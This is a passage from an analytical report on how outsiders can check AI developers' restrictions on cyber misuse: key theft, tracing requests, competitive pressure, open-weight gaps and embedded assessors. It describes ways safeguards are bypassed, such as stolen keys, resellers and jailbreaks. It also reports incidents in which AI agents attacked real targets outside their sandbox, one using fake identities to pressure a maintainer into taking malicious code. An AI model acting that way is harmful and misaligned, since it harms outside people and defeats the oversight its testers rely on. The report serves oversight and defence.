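**Expiring keys.** The seven-day limit on Anthropic's Defense Access keys would have cut the ShinyHunters affiliates' three weeks with one stolen key to one week at most, unless they could also steal the replacement. But a week is still a long time for an AI agent. If a theft is equally likely at any point in the key's life, the thief has 3.5 days left on average, and about 91% of stolen keys would outlast a typical 15.4-hour run on Zero Energy. Anthropic recommends replacing keys with temporary credentials, which a program receives after proving its identity through the customer's cloud account. This leaves no long-lived key in a file to steal. SecurityBrief reports that some malware now searches coding assistants' settings files for such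 keys.

**Hardware login keys.** A physical security key completes a login only on the genuine website, so a thief can't log in with only a password that the user typed into a fake page. It doesn't protect an API key, and it may not help if malware controls a computer where the user is already logged in.

**Address allowlists.** OpenAI accepts requests to GPT-6 Cyber only from network addresses that the customer has registered. A thief who copies the customer's key to a computer at an unregistered address cannot use it there. The control fails if the thief works from inside the customer's network, as the Binance attackers did, or sends requests through an exposed gateway whose address is registered.

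**Linked cloud accounts.** The customer proves that it controls a cloud account, for instance by creating a role there that Anthropic can check, and the approval applies only to that account. An intruder who opens a new AI service in a company's forgotten cloud account can still use the model, but only with the ordinary restrictions. Someone who takes over a linked account may get everything the approval allows.

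Google and Mandiant recommend spending caps, along with limits on which models a key can call. A cap of $1,000 a day would have prevented the largest bills, but it would still allow five typical Zero Energy runs a day, so it protects the customer's budget much better than it protects the people the intruder attacks.

An evaluator can leave a decoy key where thieves look, such as a public code repository, to test how quickly staff notice a stolen key. The rules for planted accounts also apply to decoy keys, and the developer makes sure the key never gives access to a working model. The evaluator records when somebody first tries the key and when staff disable it. The time between the two is roughly how long a real thief could have used the key.

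### Tracing one request to a person

Suppose the developer's monitoring finds a request that was clearly part of an intrusion. To find out who was responsible, an investigator has to answer these questions in order.

| Question | Where to look | Where the chain breaks |
|---|---|---|
| Which model answered, and on which platform? | The developer's or cloud provider's logs | A reseller substituted another model, or a self-hosted server kept no log |
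| Which key or login did the sender use? | The same logs | Several people or programs share it |
| Which customer does it belong to? | Billing and identity records | The customer is a front or an anonymous reseller |
| Which machine sent the request? | Network records of the developer and the customer | An exposed gateway forwarded it, so the developer sees only the gateway's address |
| Who was using that machine or app? | The customer's own logs | The customer kept none, or doesn't record users separately |
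| Did that person really send it? | An examination of the device, and an interview | Malware or a stolen login acted in the person's name |

When a subscriber to one of the $60 services sends a request, the developer can trace it to the key and the key's owner, such as a retailer, but not to the subscriber. The retailer's logs show only that no employee sent the request. Only the reseller could connect it to a subscriber, and the reseller has strong reasons not to keep records. The developer can cancel the key and warn the retailer. It might also go to court for the reseller's servers, as Microsoft did, but by then the subscriber has probably been using other keys for months.

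At Binance, an investigator who asked the same questions but stopped at the fifth could have wrongly blamed a real employee whose only mistake was running a coding test.

Investigators also have limited time before logs are deleted. OpenAI usually keeps them for up to 30 days. When Binance published its report on 3 November, a log kept that long would still have held a request from 20 October, but nothing from June, when the attack began. Under zero data retention, investigators may have only account and billing records.

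An auditor can test the whole chain by having known people send harmless, marked requests through each route and asking the developer to name the senders. The auditor should report results separately for each route and count wrong names separately from failures to name anyone, because a wrong name could get an innocent customer banned.

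## Checking whether competition weakens the restrictions

Competition between developers can make usage restrictions less effective in two ways. A developer may relax its safeguards to keep up with its rivals. Attackers can also switch once another model offers the same ability with weaker restrictions, so a developer's restrictions prevent fewer intrusions even if it doesn't relax them. A checker can look for relaxed safeguards in the developer's documents and test results, but has to test other companies' models to find out how much attackers gain by switching.

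### Why a developer might relax its filters

A developer loses money when its filters block legitimate work, while others pay for most of the damage when the filters let an attack through. In the earlier example, a wider safety margin blocked about 40,000 more harmless requests to stop roughly one more malicious one. Suppose one wrongful block in 1,000 makes a customer leave, and each customer is worth $200 a year. The developer would then lose 40 customers, or $8,000 a year, by using the wider margin. If the malicious request had a 1% chance of leading to an intrusion that cost the victim $2 million, the expected damage was $20,000. The developer might bear only 5% of that, or $1,000, through lawsuits and lost reputation. It would therefore save money by narrowing the margin, even if the wider one were better for everyone else.

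Blocking costs a developer more when customers can switch to an equally good model with looser filters. Perhaps one wrongful block in 200 then makes a customer leave, and the cost rises to $40,000. These numbers are invented, but a checker with access to the developer's accounts could replace them with real ones by comparing the cancellation rates of customers who were wrongly blocked and similar customers who weren't.

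Waiting for better safeguards also shortens the time a new model can lead the market. If a rival will overtake the model in six months, a six-week delay uses up nearly a quarter of that time.

Rivals' releases also affect which restrictions seem reasonable. Once another company's model finds certain flaws easily, Anthropic has a defensible reason, under its own categories, to allow requests to find them, whether or not any customer has complained.

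Other incentives favour strict safeguards. The dispute over a reported bypass took Fable 5 off the market for almost three weeks. Anthropic's chief executive also thinks that companies copy each other's good practices. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice had attracted them to Anthropic, and writes that those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. This is an anecdote from an interested party, and the effect is probably stronger for practices that job candidates hear about than for a filter's miss rate. Amodei also accepts that a commercial race to the bottom is "very real".

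In FAR.AI's July test, two leading models were easy to jailbreak and two others resisted. This is evidence against the strongest version of the worry, that competition forces every developer to weaken its restrictions to the level of the weakest. If it did, the four results should have been much closer together.

### What safety frameworks allow when rivals relax

Many developers publish a safety framework for handling their models' most dangerous capabilities. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by the nonprofit evaluator METR, compares twelve of these frameworks. It lists nine with conditions for halting a model's deployment and eight with conditions for halting its development. A clause about rivals can weaken these conditions.

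OpenAI has the most explicit clause. When it updated its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, OpenAI wrote that "we may adjust our requirements" if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to do four things in that case:

- confirm rigorously that the risks have actually changed
- acknowledge the adjustment publicly
- assess that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm
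- keep its safeguards "at a level more protective", presumably than the rival's

Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism at the time. OpenAI would make the assessment itself, and the "more protective" condition could allow a large change. If OpenAI blocked 90% of a type of forbidden request and the rival blocked 50%, OpenAI could fall to 60% and still meet it. The public acknowledgement is the easiest condition to check, but if OpenAI announces nothing, it may have relaxed nothing or relaxed something quietly. A checker would have to compare block rates before and after a rival's release.

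According to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August 2026, so anyone who wants to rely on the clause should check that it is still in force.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version effective from 8 July, lets the company justify going ahead partly by arguing that its own models add relatively little to the risk that other companies' models pose anyway. If it makes this argument while the overall risk is high, it must describe how its capabilities and safeguards compare with its competitors' and how the comparison affected its decision. If the argument plays a major role, the board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must both approve the risk report. A checker could read what Anthropic writes to meet these requirements, although the company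 can redact the public version.

The policy also has clauses that tighten safeguards in response to rivals. If Anthropic has strong evidence that a competitor has adopted a much better safeguard at a similar cost, it promises to make a significant effort to match that safeguard, but not necessarily to delay. Its firmer promises to delay apply only to models that could automate AI research.

This has little bearing on hacking. The policy lists four danger thresholds: two for chemical and biological weapons, one for misaligned AI in important settings and one for automated research. It has none for cyber capabilities, although METR listed cyber operations among the threats in the previous major version. Fable 5's cyber filters are based mainly on Anthropic's usage policy and its published categories, which have no conditions of this kind for relaxing the filters.

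A rival's release can also change what a framework restricts, even if the framework has no clause about rivals. In the version METR compared, Meta set its thresholds by how far a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario. Once a rival's model enables the same scenario, Meta's no longer does so uniquely, so the threshold effectively rises without Meta revising it. OpenAI's threshold for helping novices with biological weapons avoided this by measuring the help against the tools available in 2021. A developer could also set a fixed baseline year for hacking, but after a few years it would be restricting things that any free model can do.

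### Anthropic's February 2026 change

Anthropic's original policy committed it to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Anthropic removed that commitment on 24 February 2026. The news site Semafor reports that one executive told TIME it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

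Anthropic argues in its new policy that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the responsible developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic now separates what it will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. In April it clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it considers this appropriate (Anthropic, 2026).

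This is good evidence that competition weakened a safety commitment, because Anthropic gives competition as a reason. However, Anthropic was responding to a situation it expected, and as late as July it stated in its policy that this situation had not yet arisen. It may also have had another reason. Two weeks before the change, Anthropic wrote that it was becoming harder to rule out that its models had crossed the threshold for automated AI research, so the old policy may soon have become harder to keep.

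The change is much weaker evidence about hacking filters, because it concerned when Anthropic would stop building or releasing models and had no direct effect on which requests Claude refuses. Less than four months later, Anthropic released Fable 5 with a larger cyber safety margin than its earlier models, so a company can drop a promise about future models while making its present filters stricter.

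Critics have taken the change as a sign of Anthropic's priorities. In November 2026 a coalition organised by the nonprofit Center for AI Safety published a statement that Anthropic was not a safe AI company. The Next Web reported that the organisers cited the February decision and Anthropic's race to build the self-improving AI it warns about. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that several prominent safety researchers had broken with the company in the preceding months. Jacob Coxon, a former employee who resigned over safety concerns, spoke at a protest outside Anthropic's headquarters on the day its shares began trading.

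People who have worked at a company may know about pressures that outsiders can't see, so a checker should interview them. But the reported complaints are mostly about AI that builds more capable AI. They include no example of a manager who loosened a cyber filter to win customers, which is what a checker would want to ask about.

### Restrictions that became stricter

Since the summer of 2026, the developers have made several decisions against their immediate commercial interests. Anthropic accepted that Fable 5's new classifier would flag more harmless coding requests, and OpenAI warned customers that GPT-6 Astra's safeguards would interrupt legitimate work. *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI had also slowed the model's development in August because it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities. OpenAI's new monitoring added about 20%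 to its computing costs.

That monitoring is evidence that OpenAI will put resources into safety, but not that it will put them into better filters on customers. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* connects the measures to Astra's abilities and to an incident in which the company's own models broke into systems at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The measures focus on research environments, monitoring the models' reasoning, and alignment.

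In an essay made public on 30 November, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers, which were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require". Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quotes the passage but conflates the pause with a separate decision in the same essay to postpone training the next model by at least six weeks. The training delay is meant to improve alignment and make the model harder to steal. Only the release pause depends on how well Anthropic can prevent misuse by customers.

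The pause is strong evidence that competition doesn't always override the restrictions, because it delays sales of finished models and rivals can use the time. By pausing, Anthropic also admitted that the classifiers were inadequate for those models. Amodei did not publish the standard or how far the classifiers fell short of it, and a checker should ask for both before the pause ends. The pause did what it was meant to do if Anthropic resumes releases after the classifiers reach a standard it had written down beforehand, but competition becomes a plausible explanation for the resumption if it comes a week after a rival's launch, with the same miss rate as before.

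Investors didn't seem to mind the delays. Nolan reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened after the announcement. This is some evidence that investors don't always penalize caution, but one morning's price is hard to interpret. The essay also contained proposals for regulation, and there were rumours that weekend of a breakthrough in breaking encryption. Some investors may have concluded that a model worth holding back must be very powerful. The share price also doesn't measure how many customers will leave if the pause lasts.

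Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, fairly summarizes Anthropic's record by saying that the company sometimes does the right thing even when doing so hurts it, sometimes doesn't, and is sometimes forced in ways that are not obvious. A company may also be forced into stricter safeguards. For example, after a government has taken one of its models offline, it may widen its safety margins to avoid a second suspension.

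### What would show that competition caused a change

Suppose a developer starts blocking fewer cyber requests a month after a rival's launch. The timing is only weak evidence of competition, because developers release models so often that almost any change will follow some launch. The developer may instead have improved its classifier. If false positives fell from 5% to 2% while the miss rate stayed at 1%, the classifier improved. If the miss rate rose from 1% to 4%, the developer probably loosened the threshold for blocking, and the checker can then ask why.

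Comparing cyber requests with requests in another field helps rule out some causes other than competition. Suppose the developer used to block 40% of borderline cyber requests and 30% of borderline biology requests, and now blocks 25% and 29%. If the rival's launch affected only cyber work, the change left to explain is the 15-point fall in cyber minus the 1-point fall in biology, or 14 points. The subtraction removes causes that affect both filters, such as a general effort to annoy users less, but not causes specific to the cyber filter, such as a new manager.

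The checker then has to separate commercial pressure from a real fall in uplift. Suppose the rival's new model can do half of the forbidden tasks in a test set. A developer concerned only with uplift should relax its filter for those tasks and keep blocking the rest. If the developer's model now answers 40% of the tasks that the rival's model can do and still only 5% of the others, the change fits the uplift explanation. If it answers 40% of both, the developer has also released abilities that attackers couldn't get from the rival. The checker should test the rival's model with its ordinary safeguards on, because an ability that nobody outside the rival company can use does not lower uplift.

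Documents can provide more direct evidence. The best would be a record showing that safety staff recommended one threshold and a manager chose a looser one, naming lost sales as the reason. A checker should ask who proposed the change, what they knew about customers and rivals, and whether anyone tested the new setting before approving it. A company may record a more flattering reason than the real one, so documents and measurements are more convincing together.

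The timing of GPT-6.2's release shows little about whether competition weakened its restrictions. OpenAI released the model after only partly correcting the decline in jailbreak resistance. It may have been hurrying to keep up with rivals, or the decline may have been an unintended side effect of training that the company judged tolerable given its other safeguards. OpenAI has also tightened access to the earlier Astra under Daybreak Blue. To blame competition, a checker would need evidence that OpenAI had a better fix and released GPT-6.2 without waiting for it.

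### How far open-weight models trail

Even if a developer resists all of this pressure, attackers can switch to other models. Open-weight models are the clearest case because nobody can withdraw them. AISI estimated in July 2026 that the leading open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind closed models on cyber tasks, compared with 6 to 10 months through most of 2025.

For *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 tasks, which ranged from beginner level to problems for experts with over ten years' experience. It also ran the models on The Last Ones, the 32-step simulated network. For each open-weight model, it then looked for a closed model with similar results and counted the months between the two releases.

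| Open-weight model | Test | Closed model with similar results | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 70 separate tasks | Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 70 separate tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| GLM-5.2 | The Last Ones | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | The Last Ones | None; it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5 | More than 7 months |

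The estimate of 4 to 7 months therefore describes the best open-weight model, which is the right one for a checker to use because attackers can use it too. AISI treats the result from the simulated network as weaker evidence because it comes from fewer tests. AISI also thinks it slightly underestimated the open-weight models, because it did not try to get the best possible performance from them.

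Refusals were a minor obstacle. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally declined a task, but AISI got around this with little effort. The open-weight models were also cheaper. A full-length run on the network cost about $85 with either Claude Opus model, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

Soon afterwards, AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested Kimi K3, a newer model from Moonshot AI (CAISI, 2026). They disabled the safeguards on the American models to measure those models' full capabilities. Kimi K3 kept its safeguards, but they did not stop it from attempting exploits or attacks.

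| Measure | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Most cyber-capable US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on a test of exploit development | 32% | 24% | Significantly higher |
| Exploits that could run the attacker's code, of 41 tasks | 0 | Not stated | 20 on average |
| Average step reached on The Last Ones, of 32 | 17 | 11 | 28.5 |
| Complete runs of The Last Ones, of 10 | 1 | Not stated | Up to 7 |

TechInformed reports that Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July and later published its weights. How far it trailed the best American models depends on the measure. Kimi K3 completed The Last Ones about three months after Claude Mythos Preview first did. But it succeeded in only one of ten attempts, far less reliably than those models, and it never achieved the most serious kind of exploit.

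A low success rate protects a network only if failures cost the attacker something. If Kimi K3's true success rate were 10%, ten independent attempts would include at least one success about 65% of the time. On a network that nobody watches, the attacker just pays for ten runs. On a well-monitored one, the nine failures give the defenders nine chances to notice. (The true rate is very uncertain, since one success in ten is compatible with anything from under 1% to about 45%.)

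### Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5

A rival's closed model can arrive much sooner than an open-weight one. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected partners because of its hacking abilities. A few weeks later OpenAI made GPT-5.5 generally available. AISI found GPT-5.5 to be among the strongest models it had tested on cyber tasks and the second to complete one of its simulated attacks. AISI counted both models' gains in cyber capability among the largest since it began testing.

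If the public could use GPT-5.5's full abilities, Anthropic's restriction kept that level of ability from attackers for only a few weeks. But OpenAI had put filters around the model, and a capability test does not measure how much users can still do with those filters in place. AISI's experts got past an earlier version of the filters in six hours, so a skilled attacker might have gained something close to Mythos Preview's abilities in the spring, though a careless one probably did not.

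The two releases don't show that competition made OpenAI less careful. OpenAI may have planned its release before it knew how Anthropic would handle Mythos Preview, or it may have had more confidence in its filters. Anthropic took a similar approach with Fable 5 in June. The release of GPT-5.5 may have made that decision easier, but so may two months of work on classifiers. To find out whether competition played a part, a checker would need the release plans from before April and the reasons for any later changes.

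For the same reason, AISI's 4 to 7 month gap to open-weight models is closer to an upper limit on how long a restriction works. The restriction loses most of its value once attackers get the ability from any source, including a rival's closed model with weak filters, a jailbreak or a stolen key.

### Whether restrictions still buy time

The usual argument for restrictions on closed models is that even a short delay is valuable. AISI calls the delay preparation time. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls it a "defender's window", in which defenders can use advanced AI to fix weaknesses before the same abilities become widely available to attackers.

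How much a delay is worth depends on how fast defenders work. Suppose the restricted model can exploit a certain set of weak systems, and defenders with access to it fix half of the remaining ones every three months. After *t* months, the share still exposed is

0.5^(t/3)

| Delay before attackers get the ability | Share still exposed if defenders halve it every 3 months | Share still exposed if they halve it every 12 months |
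|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 79% | 94% |
| 5.5 months (middle of the present range) | 28% | 73% |
| 8 months (middle of the 2025 range) | 16% | 63% |

In this example, the shorter gap leaves nearly twice as many systems exposed as in 2025 if defenders are fast, but defenders' speed matters more than the change in the gap. A developer that keeps attackers out for five and a half months but refuses most defenders may protect fewer systems than one that keeps attackers out for a month less but gives defenders good access. The argument for restrictions therefore depends on the trusted access programmes, and defenders who can't get into them have reason to complain.

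The example leaves out new flaws, which programmers keep adding, and old equipment that nobody can update. Both make the delay less valuable. But some attackers will not switch to another model, or will switch to a worse one and fail more often, so a restriction may keep preventing some intrusions after the delay ends.

The argument therefore holds only for a limited time, and only if defenders use that time. If the gap of 4 to 7 months also applied to GPT-6.2 Astra, an open-weight model of similar ability would appear between March and June 2027. It could appear later, because AISI warns that its estimate does not predict whether open-weight models will repeat the jumps that closed models made from April 2026 onwards. It could also appear sooner, since the gap has been narrowing.

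A developer that claims its restrictions reduce intrusions should date the claim. Once another model can do most of the restricted tasks, the developer can no longer claim the same reduction, though its filters may work as well as before. The checker can run the same tasks about once a month on the best open-weight model and on rival closed models as customers receive them. It should also record how many known weaknesses defenders have fixed since the last test.

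## Deciding who checks, with what access and powers

The best checker depends on the claim being checked, because the candidates differ greatly in what they can see and do. Anyone with an ordinary account can count a model's refusals. But only someone with access to the company's files can find a record showing that a manager loosened a filter to win customers, which no outside test could establish.

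| Checker | What they can see | Who can edit the findings | What follows from a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's own staff | Everything the company keeps | The company | Whatever its managers decide |
| Hired testers | The model, sometimes without safeguards or with live feedback from the classifiers | The developer, which may have to approve publication | The developer can fix the problem or delay release |
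| Embedded assessors | Selected internal models, records and staff | The assessor, but the developer can redact | Publicity, and whatever the developer decides |
| Government institutes | Models before release, often without safeguards | The institute, though it depends on developers for access | Advice to the developer and the government |
| Regulators | What the law lets them demand, including logs and internal decisions | The regulator, which has to protect trade secrets | Fines, orders or limits on sales |
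| Courts | Documents and witnesses that the parties obtain | The judge, who may seal evidence | Damages or a binding order |

Hired testers have the least freedom to publish. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), which includes excerpts from its contracts, OpenAI reviews and approves publications for confidentiality and accuracy, and treats results from unreleased models as confidential unless it agrees otherwise in writing. The contract terms are confidential too, so a tester who found a serious failure before launch might be unable to publish it or explain why.

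OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors and says that no payment depends on the result. SecureBio published its finding that an early GPT-6.2 Astra rarely refused certain biology requests, so OpenAI doesn't suppress every unfavorable finding. However, readers can't tell how many others went unpublished.

### METR at Anthropic and four assessors at OpenAI

An embedded assessor works inside the company for weeks or months. Anthropic announced on 15 October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that it had started to give METR staff "employee-like access". EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six METR employees have company equipment and workspace, and that Anthropic can require them to redact some sensitive findings. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic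 cannot veto their conclusions. METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments, though companies supply access and free use of their models.

*Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026), an early report, shows how much redaction can matter. METR could freely state its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR had the right to disclose this, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know roughly what is missing, but they have to trust METR's judgement of it.

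*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026) questions METR's independence. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges thinks an accountant with such ties would have to withdraw from an audit. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to bank supervisors, but Gyges points out that Anthropic can revoke all of METR's authority.

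The objection about authority is the stronger one. METR discloses its ties and the redactions, so readers can discount its findings accordingly, but disclosure would not let METR stay if Anthropic asked it to leave. Anthropic would harm its reputation by doing that, but it could still do it, whereas a bank cannot send its supervisors away.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised employee-like access in September. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organisations:

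- Apollo Research will investigate whether models try to subvert their own oversight. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months.
- Goodfire will analyse the inner workings of models, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers monitor and debug training.
- METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and reward. A further test of OpenAI's monitors is planned.
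- Transluce will review the quality of OpenAI's internal alignment tests for six weeks from early December.

These terms are narrower than Altman's promise. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that Transluce's access is not comparable to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

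OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. This may be reasonable for a first pilot, but an employee who knows that a filter was loosened for commercial reasons is unlikely to say so through a process that starts by notifying the employer.

Under its terms, as quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo also has to get OpenAI's formal confirmation before it publishes anything it learned from employees, unless it can establish the fact independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so. Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors but concludes that the programme does not meet Altman's commitment.

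### Government testing in Britain and the United States

AISI tests models by agreement with their developers. For GPT-5.6, it could read the safety reasoner's written reasoning. Developers also let it switch off safeguards to measure a model's full abilities. AISI has better technical access than most outsiders, but it cannot order a developer to fix a jailbreak or postpone a release.

Its American counterpart, CAISI, also relies on voluntary agreements. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), these cover testing before release for national security risks, with a focus on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. Hale (2026) reported on 24 June in *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'* that OpenAI, Google and others were submitting models for review but that the White House was still urging Meta to join.

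On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), which rejects "overly burdensome regulation". It gave federal agencies until 1 August to design a voluntary framework for developers to work with the government before releasing a model (Rubin, Gass et al., 2026). The order also directs the Attorney General to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to break into or damage computers.

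The agencies also had to create a classified process for measuring models' cyber capabilities. According to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*, this process sets the threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model", and the director of the National Security Agency is involved in that designation.

The order leaves the purpose of early access rather unclear. Insurance Journal's *Trump Takes Hands-Off Approach to AI Cybersecurity in New Order* (2026) notes that the order gives no specifics on safety testing, and quotes a sceptic asking what the government would do with a model it received 30 days early. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the White House finalised the testing framework in August. The White House had still not published it on 10 September,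 when CBS News ran *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

If the American tests measure only how well a model can hack, as AISI's Zero Energy runs did, the government will learn which models need good safeguards but not whether those models have them.

### Which arrangements cover cyber safeguards

| Arrangement | Does it test whether customers can misuse the model for intrusion? |
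|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Possibly, but its November report is about how much AI speeds up research |
| OpenAI's four embedded assessors | No, on the scopes announced so far |
| AISI | Yes. It searched for jailbreaks in GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 and Fable 5 |
| CAISI | Yes for Fable 5, but the public has its verdict only in Anthropic's words |
| US executive order | It covers hacking ability; nothing public shows that it covers safeguards |

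OpenAI says its first assessments focus on "alignment and safeguards for models during training and internal use". This focus responds to the summer's incidents, in which agents exceeded their instructions, but it leaves out customers who deliberately break the rules. According to Amodei, the evaluators' role at Anthropic includes verifying that the company follows its safety practices. METR could reasonably read this to include customer vetting and account bans, but Anthropic has not committed to such a review.

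Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that many risks depend on a company's procedures as much as on its model, so testing the finished model just before release misses them. Apollo is mainly concerned with models that work against their developers, but the argument applies at least as well to hacking by customers. For example, AISI can find a jailbreak without working inside the company, but it would need inside access to find out how many flagged accounts went unreviewed.

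The developers could close most of this gap without creating a new institution. They could ask an embedded team to draw the samples of trusted-access approvals, read the counts of flagged and reviewed accounts, and run the planted-account test, while AISI and CAISI keep searching for jailbreaks. The team would need people with experience investigating intrusions, which takes different skills from studying misaligned models.

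### Showing that the tested system is the one customers use

AISI could not verify OpenAI's final fix for GPT-5.5 because the version it received was wrongly configured. A tester can avoid this problem only if it knows the exact configuration as well as the model's name, because the response to a request also depends on the classifiers and their blocking thresholds, the hidden instructions that come with the model, the customer's approvals, and the platform.

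The developer should give the tester a version record that lists all of these, with a cryptographic hash of each file. A hash is a short code computed from a file's contents, and in practice any change to the file produces a different code. If the hashes from the test match those in the developer's deployment records, the files are the same. A match doesn't prove that the public service runs those files, so an embedded assessor should also check the servers' own records.

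The record goes out of date quickly. Anthropic trained and deployed a new cyber classifier for Fable 5 within three weeks of the Amazon report. A developer that changes something every two weeks would make about 13 changes between tests held six months apart. Repeating expert red-teaming after each change would be expensive, but the tester can rerun a fixed set of requests each time and call the experts back when the results shift.

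The tester can also buy ordinary accounts without telling the developer which ones they are. As with planted accounts, the developer agrees to the purchases in advance but doesn't tell the staff who run the safeguards. The tester sends the same requests through these accounts and to the version supplied for testing. Requests for an exploit against a deliberately insecure training program work well here too.

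Suppose the supplied version blocks 285 of 300 such requests and the public version, tested through purchased accounts, blocks 270 of 300. The difference is 5 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1 to 9 points, so the public version is probably weaker. With 100 requests each and the same block rates, the interval would run from about −2 to 12 points, and the tester could not tell whether the public version was weaker.

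Testing through purchased accounts can also make the restrictions look stricter than they normally are. GPT-6 Astra refuses more dual-use requests from users whom OpenAI has flagged as high risk, and OpenAI may soon flag an account that asks only for exploits. The tester should therefore spread the requests over many accounts, mix them with ordinary work, and analyse the first requests from each account separately.

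### When a test harms outsiders

In July 2026, a routine UK AISI evaluation turned into a security incident. According to the institute's *Incident Report*, it was comparing two simulated networks by having seven models attempt a hacking challenge on them, in 122 runs total. AISI had given the models internet access so that they could download tools as a human attacker would, and had switched off the developers' cyber classifiers.

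In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 actions against real people and organisations. The most serious was an attempt to insert malicious code into a public open-source project. The agent used fake identities it had created to pressure the project's maintainer, who refused the code. AISI found no evidence of resulting real-world harm, but acknowledged that several cases came close to causing harm and that avoiding it depended on human vigilance.

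| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned action | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

Going by the table, Mythos 5 did this in 21% of its runs, but that is a poor estimate of how often it would happen elsewhere. The runs were not independent, because one agent left messages and accounts online that later agents found and used. Most of the actions also came from a single line of activity by one agent.

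AISI named several causes. It had not told the agents what they must not do on the internet, and in some runs an error in the instructions led an agent to believe that the challenge had no solution within the rules. OpenAI (2026) adds that the instructions identified the networks to attack and several systems that were off limits. AISI also had no monitoring designed to watch the evaluation in real time. The activity began on 25 July, and general security monitoring detected unusual data transfers on 28 July. AISI contained the activity within about an hour of that detection. Out-Law's *UK security body confirms ‘unprompted’ cyber attacks by AI agents* reports that AISI disabled access to the models for all users the same day and briefed the National Cyber Security Centre.

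A similar failure happened at Irregular, which tests models for OpenAI. Irregular had told the models that they had no internet access, but a configuration error let them connect. The fictional target also happened to share its name with a real website, and a model exploited the real site, apparently mistaking it for part of the simulation. OpenAI said Irregular had found no impact beyond the site's own data, though its audit was still going on.

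These incidents justify containing tests better, but they are a weak reason to test safeguards less. Both happened during tests of what models can do, with some protections reduced. A test of whether the classifiers block forbidden requests leaves the classifiers on and usually needs no internet connection. Testing whether a jailbroken agent can still complete an attack does carry the danger seen in these incidents, so it needs a closed network.

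AISI now requires a specific justification for internet access and is adding finer network controls, live monitoring and checks that each task has a legitimate solution. It also plans an independent review by METR. OpenAI said it would review its rules for outside testing, including when to allow internet access or reduced safeguards and when to stop a test.

### Customers' privacy and the security of the checkers

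To judge whether a ban was correct, an assessor may have to read what the customer wrote, which may be confidential. The assessor can limit the exposure by reading only a sample, with names removed, on the developer's machines and keeping only counts. If the customer's account has zero data retention, there may be nothing to read.

Each outsider with access is another target for attackers. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026. Attackers stole one of its API keys for public models, and later probed its public systems. METR believes they reached no sensitive information. A checker that held unreleased jailbreaks or a list of undetected attackers would be a much more attractive target, so a developer has good reason to require strong security. The checker should also disclose its own security incidents, as METR did.

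### What developers may keep out of a report

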